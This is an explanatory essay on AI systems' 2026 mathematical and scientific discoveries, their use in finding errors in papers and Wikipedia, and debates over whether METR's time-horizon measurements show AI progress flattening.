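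The full proof came on November 20 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the search toward certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, taking on more of the work over time. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement it proves, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

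Several other famous problems fell in the same months:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September, an OpenAI model proved that the equations physicists use for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second solution ever to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis became the third.
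- **Local smoothing.** OpenAI's models proved this 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus in October. OpenAI published the proof that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).
- **VP ≠ VNP.** On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of this algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result in his field so far that year.
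- **Exotic spheres.** In papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar described the work in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this proof used many things "people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. Patel had expected this kind of discovery from a system with so much in its memory. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to Keating at first glance.

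Nobody could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Without a program like Lean to check the proof, mathematicians would have had about a quarter of a million pages from a system that sometimes makes things up, and little reason to believe the conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

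### Models that share knowledge and models that create it

Tom Cunningham offered an explanation of the change in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (January 2026), several months before most of these results. He distinguishes between two kinds of language model. "Knowledge-sharing" models learn from human judgment, so they can answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but rarely beyond it. "Knowledge-creating" models learn from the world, for instance by running a program and measuring its speed, so they can go further. He treats the distinction as a continuum and thinks developers have recently begun to move along it.

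He expects knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating models to benefit differently from more computing. You can learn roughly what an expert would think from one query to a knowledge-sharing model, and a hundred more queries add little. It can be worth running a knowledge-creating model for billions of tokens on one problem if many people can use the solution.

A toy economy shows why it matters for transformative AI whether language models share existing knowledge or discover something new. Suppose the economy makes one product, 100 people each have one hour to work, and the best known recipe takes two hours of labor per unit. In Cunningham's model, the person with that recipe hires everyone else, so the economy makes 50 units. If a language model teaches everyone the recipe, output stays at 50 and only the inventor's profit disappears. If it finds a recipe that takes one hour, output doubles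 to 100. In a real economy, sharing knowledge also raises output, because the best methods are never in use everywhere. But sharing can only bring everyone up to the best existing method, so the gains eventually run out.

The early results from systems of the second kind were modest. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In this system, language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

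Cunningham also considers the objection that discovery will stall for lack of experiments, since even an automated biologist needs a laboratory. He thinks this depends on how complicated the subject is. If a few underlying factors explain most of what happens, as with the orbits of the planets, then thinking harder about existing data can reveal a lot. If thousands of factors matter independently, nothing replaces new data. He points out that many fields that seemed to depend on thousands of factors turned out to depend on a few. Nobody can say in advance which is true of nutrition or economic policy, and the length of any plateau in those fields may depend on the answer.

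His distinction fits the timing of the discoveries well, but it concerns what models can add to knowledge, whereas the plateau argument also concerns how they handle errors already in it.

### Mistakes in published papers

Scientific papers contain many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published papers about AI. They then ran the same model a second time to try to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers.

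The team then checked 316 of these flags by hand, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Most of the errors were minor, but the checkers judged that 86 might affect how a reader understands the results. To estimate how many errors the system misses, the team planted 90 in papers of their own, and the system found 60 percent of them. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the average paper contains about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6, or between six and seven errors.

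Newer systems do better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted number to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. The best system in astrophysics found 71 percent of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81 percent. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10 percent on clean copies. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized the correct versions.

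The choice of model made the largest difference. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 3 percent even in machine learning, the field those reviews came from. Its size may explain part of that failure, but learning to write like a reviewer clearly isn't enough to make a model good at finding errors.

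AI systems also found more errors when they could check a paper's calculations and citations. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 percent of the numerical errors in astrophysics when it only read the paper, and 91 percent when it could also write and run code. For mathematical errors, the figure rose from 55 to 71 percent. The only system that always had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47 percent of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 percent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned the literature.

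Models have less to calculate in psychology papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors across ten of them, with help from Claude. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because researchers who leave out inconvenient results can make a chance result look like a real effect.

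Litvak's score doesn't include the time needed to check the systems' pooled comments. The eleven systems in his ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many of these must be duplicates or point out genuine problems in the original papers, but he did not measure how many were wrong. If a person needs five minutes to judge a comment, checking one paper's comments would take about 30 hours.

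Voting on the comments would shorten the list, but the voters are not independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. This doesn't contradict Litvak's result, because pooling helps even if only one system notices an error, while voting requires most of them to notice it.

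Some models are useless as error detectors because they flag nearly every article without naming a specific error that people can check. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90 percent of the articles in six of the journals. Bianchi and colleagues' system also flagged nearly every paper, but it named specific errors, and people who checked a sample of them agreed with five out of six.

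Language models have found errors in theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the best journals in mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand. They reviewed every translation and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. In 7 of the 50 papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption. One of these theorems fails when a certain quantity equals 1, because the logarithm of that quantity is then zero.

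Nearly all of these gaps are trivial, and experts would fill them without thinking. But in another 11 cases, the models found mistakes in the mathematicians' translations, even though people experienced in this work had already reviewed them carefully. Such mistakes matter because even a perfect proof checker can't detect that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

These studies are hard to reconcile with Brette's view that a language model leaves the contradictions in the literature unresolved. Models can find contradictions and can often identify which side is wrong. But nearly all the errors they have found so far contradict something readily available, such as another line in the paper, a calculation or a cited source. They are mostly random errors made by one team rather than by a whole field.

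### Errors in Wikipedia

An encyclopedia is a better place to look for mistakes that spread from one source to another. In October 2025, Tilman Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, asked ChatGPT every day to find at least one error in the featured article on the site's front page. Featured articles have passed a review for accuracy and make up about 0.1 percent of the encyclopedia. Bayer found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles (*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, 2025).

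The headline makes the model sound more accurate than it was. The model reported 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them, or 68 percent. He often had to study the subject at length before he could judge whether a reported error was real. One false alarm arose because the model measured an archaeological site's distance from the sea from the wrong point on the coast.

Most of the valid errors were easy to see once someone had pointed them out. An article on a New York skyscraper gave 67 floors in the text and 70 in a summary box, apparently because a vandal had changed the number in 2020. Another article claimed that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946, although its own source mentioned primitive roads from the early 1800s.

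In a harder case, Wikipedia said that *People* magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second on its list of the sexiest men alive in 2014. ChatGPT objected that the magazine names one winner and doesn't rank the others. Bayer thought this was probably right, but a news article that Wikipedia cited clearly supported the claim, so he recorded the case as inconclusive. This is a small example of a model questioning an error that one source had copied or inferred from another. It could do so because it had web access and could look for what *People* had published.

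Finding such problems without human help is still difficult. Semnani and colleagues tested their system on 478 Wikipedia facts, of which 41 percent contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. Given a random contradictory fact and a random consistent one, the system rated the contradictory one as more suspicious about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It worked better as an assistant, helping eight experienced editors find 65 percent more inconsistencies per hour than they did with ordinary search tools and chatbots.

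AI can also add errors to the record faster than people remove them, and future models will learn from the papers containing those errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for citations of works that don't exist. The team chose citations because they are easy to verify, and noted that the same problem probably affects other kinds of knowledge work.

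### Beliefs that experts shared

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is the closest case so far of a model rejecting something that nearly every expert believed. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more. For nearly 80 years, most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better than the scaled grid.

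In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof. The model's arrangements contain at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, the factor *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it eventually exceeds any factor the conjecture allowed as *n* grows.

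A general-purpose reasoning model found the answer, and its construction uses algebraic number theory, a field that few people had connected with this kind of geometry. Specialists in that field already knew the ideas, so the proof combined existing knowledge in a new way. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, the prompt specified only that a solution must either prove or disprove the conjecture. The model tried to disprove it, although most people who had written about the problem believed it was true.

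This is direct evidence against the idea that a model can't correct a belief its sources share. It's not conclusive, partly because mathematicians had always called the claim a conjecture, so the sources marked the belief as uncertain, which textbooks in other fields often fail to do. OpenAI also tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the success it announced was one that stood out among other attempts.

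A similar case from cryptography involves HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that is meant to stay secure even against quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as the work of an international team that included Leiden researchers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

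The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program recovers a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version, in under four hours on a 96-core server. HAWK was not yet in use. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The reviewers had looked for a flaw in HAWK and found none, but they had never proved it secure. People come to trust most things in cryptography and in much of science this way. An attack doesn't need reviewers to confirm it, because running it shows whether it produces the secret key.

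Anthropic published some of the prompts from its cryptography work. In one, quoted by Willison (2026), a researcher complains that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". He had to keep pushing them toward results worth publishing. If the models learned this pessimism from human writing, an inherited belief held them back until someone overruled it. In cryptography, a person could keep insisting because a failed attempt uses up only computing time.

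### Where checking is slow or uncertain

Every clear success so far, then, comes with a fast and trustworthy test, partly because discoveries without one are hard to count. The August survey could cover only fields with a list of problems or a record to beat, where results are usually easy to check. Historians and philosophers judge one another's work by argument, over years, so a model's brilliant idea about the fall of Rome would not appear in any data series.

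Slow experiments cause a similar delay. If a model suggested a new use for an old drug in mid-2026, no long clinical trial could have confirmed it by December. The lack of a famous medical cure, which was Patel's example, is therefore weak evidence that models can't suggest one. Progress in chess engines has not sped up either, and this is stronger evidence of a limit in that field, because tests can confirm a better engine within days.

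There is some direct evidence about judgment in these fields, and it is less encouraging. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. By contrast, when an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics, it raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. In the second task, unlike the first, the agent could compare its results with published numbers.

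In February 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on the claims it was investigating. Just before publishing each article, its reporters asked the models a neutral question about the claim. The false claim was already circulating but Full Fact's correction was not, so the models had less chance to copy the right answer. Their errors included saying that footage came from Iran or Israel when it didn't, and accepting AI-generated political banners as real. Full Fact concluded that people can't rely on these models to check facts, especially in breaking news. Some of the mistakes involve recognizing images more than weighing evidence, so they don't show that false beliefs in the training text were to blame.

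*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that models improve at difficult questions because the human writing they draw on changes or because developers add corrections by hand, not because they reason better. It tests this with a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing among three doors on a game show. A panel of people and a panel of models gave very different answers. The paper predicts that models will soon match people on the new version, once people have written about it. It also describes "overshadowing", where a famous answer is so common in the text that models repeat it even when a small change to the question has made it nonsensical.

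This can't be true of models in general, because a model disproved the unit distance conjecture when nobody had written down a disproof for it to copy or added the answer by hand. But the paper may well describe what happens where developers have no way to check answers during training. On such questions, a model relies mainly on human writing, so it improves as that writing improves.

In history, some of the remaining errors could be much harder to fix than others. It is easy to check whether a document gives the year as 1492 or 1515, and models can already help with the many small contradictions of this kind in Wikipedia's history articles. It is harder to settle whether a war had economic or religious causes. More computing can turn up every relevant document, but it can't rerun the war, and the historians whose judgment would have to serve as the training reward disagree with one another.

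## Measured trends: is progress flattening?

Individual discoveries show what models can do, but not how quickly they are improving. The best-known measure of that pace comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. That measure has risen steeply for years, but in early 2026 three researchers argued that the rise had already begun to slow.

### How METR measures ability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

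METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, researchers fit this curve to the agent's successes and failures:

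*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

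A 50 percent success rate can be an average over tasks that a model always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks in between. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a graph means exponential growth, with the horizon doubling at regular intervals. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the line fitted very well (*R*² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

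The measured speed of progress depends on which tasks are in the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the models' time horizons again. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models had not changed, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent.

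### The latest estimates

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year.

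Together with the figures that the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, collected in April, this gives the following approximate horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
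| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 40 hours |

The last figures are much less certain than the early ones. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, the method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had.

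According to METR (2026), in a March note on the uncertainties, none of those tasks took more than 30 hours. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated. The November update added much longer tasks, so the 40-hour figure should be more reliable than it would have been in the spring. But it comes from a different set of tasks than the 12-hour figure, so the growth between them is hard to state exactly.

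The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their horizons would grow quickly through the easy range, and then progress would appear to slow. The leading models crossed most of that range between 2023 and late 2024, and their horizons have grown at least as fast since then, even though each doubling now adds more difficulty.

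### A curve that should have bent already

The early part of an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*, looks almost the same as an exponential. The curve stops speeding up at an *inflection point*, then levels off toward a ceiling. METR rejected this shape because its data showed no sign of slowing.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. They took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

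*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂),

where *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

They also proposed a more detailed model, in which two technologies multiply each other's effect:

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

Base ability, *b*, comes from pretraining and the ordinary refinement that follows. Reasoning ability, *r*, comes from training a model to think at length before it answers, and counts as zero for models that don't do this. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The paper's forecast was therefore a plateau soon after mid-2026 unless there was a new advance.

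Because the technologies' effects multiply, separate S-curves can look like one long exponential. If two technologies each grow by a factor of 3 per year, their product grows by a factor of 9. When the first levels off, the product still grows by a factor of 3. Growth stops only when the second levels off too. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. On their view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that researchers will keep making breakthroughs at regular intervals.

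To compare the curves, they calculated the average squared difference between each curve and METR's estimates. Taking the square root turns this into a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
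| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

The comparison favors the single S-curve, which seems to win easily. It was the only curve fitted to minimize squared error in minutes. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models were fitted to successes and failures on individual tasks. Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to recent models. Predicting 10.8 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5.4 adds exactly as much error as predicting 178.4 for one with a horizon of 173, although the first prediction is off by a factor of two and the second by 3 percent.

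Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that they judged each curve on the same 15 AI models they had used to fit it, that their statistical models have more parameters than METR's, and that the multiplication is an unvalidated assumption. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. They propose settling the matter by checking which curve better predicts later AI models.

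### What happened next

Those later models now exist. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 6, 2025. The models in the data released on either side of that date were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. The single S-curve's ceiling must therefore be near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

In December 2025, METR had already estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that estimate alone could not refute the curve. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 nearly did two months later. Even if METR's new tasks inflated every recent estimate by 55 percent, as they did for GPT-5, the curve's ceiling would rise only to about five hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is about eight times that ceiling.

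The two-part model allowed for more growth. It stayed close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026 and then fell behind. Starting from the 56 minutes METR estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and doubling every 196 days, the exponential reaches a little over five hours by July 2026. Reasoning ability would then be about halfway up its S-curve, so if base ability had already leveled off, the horizon could at most roughly double again, to about 11 hours. The actual horizon in autumn 2026 is far above both that limit and the old exponential, which would have reached only seven or eight hours by October.

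Ge and colleagues could fairly reply that their forecast assumed no further breakthrough. But that condition makes the two-part model hard to refute, since any continued growth could be the start of a third S-curve. A breakthrough supports the model only if researchers can identify it separately from the growth it is supposed to explain.

The use of AI to develop AI may be speeding up progress. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the result. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further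 progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. METR also noted that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The steady acceleration appears only with Anthropic's unreleased models included.

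### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The failure of one S-curve doesn't prove that growth has no limit. Suppose two S-curves both start at a horizon of 1 hour and grow at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other of 1,000. If *E* is the horizon that pure exponential growth would have reached and *K* is the ceiling, the S-curve is at

*h* = *K* · *E* / (*E* + *K* − 1).

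In hours, this gives:

| Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 512 | 84 | 339 |

When the exponential reaches 8 hours, the two S-curves differ by only 6 percent, which no test of AI is precise enough to detect. METR says its choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Even when the exponential reaches 64 hours, the S-curves differ by a factor of only about 1.5, so a single model's horizon would still not be enough to distinguish them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, contains both values.

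Several models released over a year would give better evidence, because their errors partly cancel out. But an error that affects all of them, such as a shortage of hard tasks, would not cancel out. By the time the evidence was clear, growth toward the lower ceiling would be mostly over. METR defends its exponential on the same grounds, arguing that if the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

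This also limits what optimists can infer. Current growth is as compatible with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, as with no ceiling. Ge and colleagues made a testable prediction only because they placed the inflection point in the past. An S-curve with its inflection point in 2030 would fit the present data about as well as an exponential.

### When the test runs out

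Most tests of AI report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot rise above 100. Suppose every task on a test takes a person one hour, and a model's horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals. With β = 1, its scores at horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours would be 50, 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 percent. Each doubling adds fewer points than the one before, so a graph of the scores flattens even though the horizon is still doubling at the same rate.

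Researchers call a test *saturated* when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used tests of language models and found that 29 were saturated. They compare the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ with the gap that chance could produce:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−*R*²)

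The standard error SE depends on the scores and the size of the test. The team replaces the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. If a test has 10,000 questions and the five best models score between 94 and 95 percent, saturation is about 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the team classes as very high.

A test on which the five best models scored between 30 and 31 percent would have an even higher index, about 0.98, because the index measures only how close the models' scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues therefore distinguish saturation proper, where scores are also close to the highest achievable, from *stagnation*, where the best models score about the same for some other reason. Stagnation could reflect a real limit on ability, but it could also come from noise or a flaw in the test. It can also end when a new kind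 of model arrives, as happened on some mathematics tests once models learned to reason at length. The team admits that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart, because researchers rarely know the highest achievable score.

Older tests were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions secret made little difference. If leaked answers were the main reason for high scores, secret tests should have taken longer to saturate. However, only 4 of the 60 tests were secret, too few to rule out leaks as the main reason.

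Models that score about the same on one test can score very differently on another. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the five best coding models as of March 2026 differed by at most 1.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The same models differed by up to 9.1 points on a test of graduate-level science. Someone who looked only at the coding scores might have concluded that the leading companies had all reached the same limit.

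Indexes that combine many tests reduce this problem, but they can hide differences between abilities. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on the research group Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. An overall score can therefore rise because of mathematics while some other ability stands still, which is the kind of plateau Byrnes now has in mind.

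### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of what people do at work. In its November update, METR tried to cover some of that other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

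Results from ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same gap appears inside the companies that build the models. He used benchmark scores to derive horizons at 80 percent success, a stricter version of METR's measure, and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of early September, benchmark scores implied a horizon of about 27 hours, while OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

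Naam discusses the objection that a few impossible tasks could account for some of this gap. Suppose nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks in a company's records. To succeed at 80 percent overall, a model would then have to succeed at 94 percent of the others. With β = 1, that shortens the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 4, far less than the factor of 33. Most of the gap probably arises because real work is messier and depends on knowledge that an outsider lacks. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

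The rate of improvement matters more than the level in judging whether AI is reaching a plateau, because a model could be weak at real work but improving quickly. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from different starting points. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend, but if the slower growth continued for a few years, it would be good evidence of a slowdown in the abilities that matter most to the economy.

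### What the gains cost

Progress could also slow because each further gain requires too much computing. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument about reinforcement learning in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using graphs that OpenAI published about its first reasoning models. He estimated that an improvement that takes 100 times as much computing when a model answers questions would take about 10,000 times as much computing if it came from reinforcement learning instead. A jump in ability like that between successive numbered GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

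Developers could afford such increases at first because they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $100, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning raises its cost to $100 million, which only doubles the total. The next millionfold increase would cost $100 trillion. Ord thought that developers had already made most of the inexpensive increases by late 2025, and concluded that progress from additional computing would slow.

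*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, similarly predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. The post reported growth of about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold per year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

Falling prices weaken Ord's conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. If costs keep falling 13-fold per year, an answer that needs 100 times as much computing as is affordable today will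 become affordable in less than two years.

But this is the cost of using models, and Ord's largest numbers concern the cost of training them. Epoch AI's estimate does not show that training is getting cheaper at the same rate. Even if it were, a millionfold increase would take more than five years to become affordable. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so cheap models may get part of their ability from expensive ones. Falling prices make it unlikely that today's abilities will stay expensive, but new ones could still be expensive to create.

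METR's finding about Anthropic weakens the argument more. Ord calculated what more computing would achieve with the methods of 2025. If Anthropic's progress became twice as fast without faster growth in computing, better methods must have contributed much of the gain. His figures may be accurate for reinforcement learning as it was then but still predict the overall pace of progress poorly.

### Why a trend line cannot identify the cause

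If horizons stopped growing next year, the graph would look the same whether developers had run out of text, money or ideas, or METR had run out of hard tasks. A trend line relates ability only to the date, and many things change over time, so it can't identify the cause.

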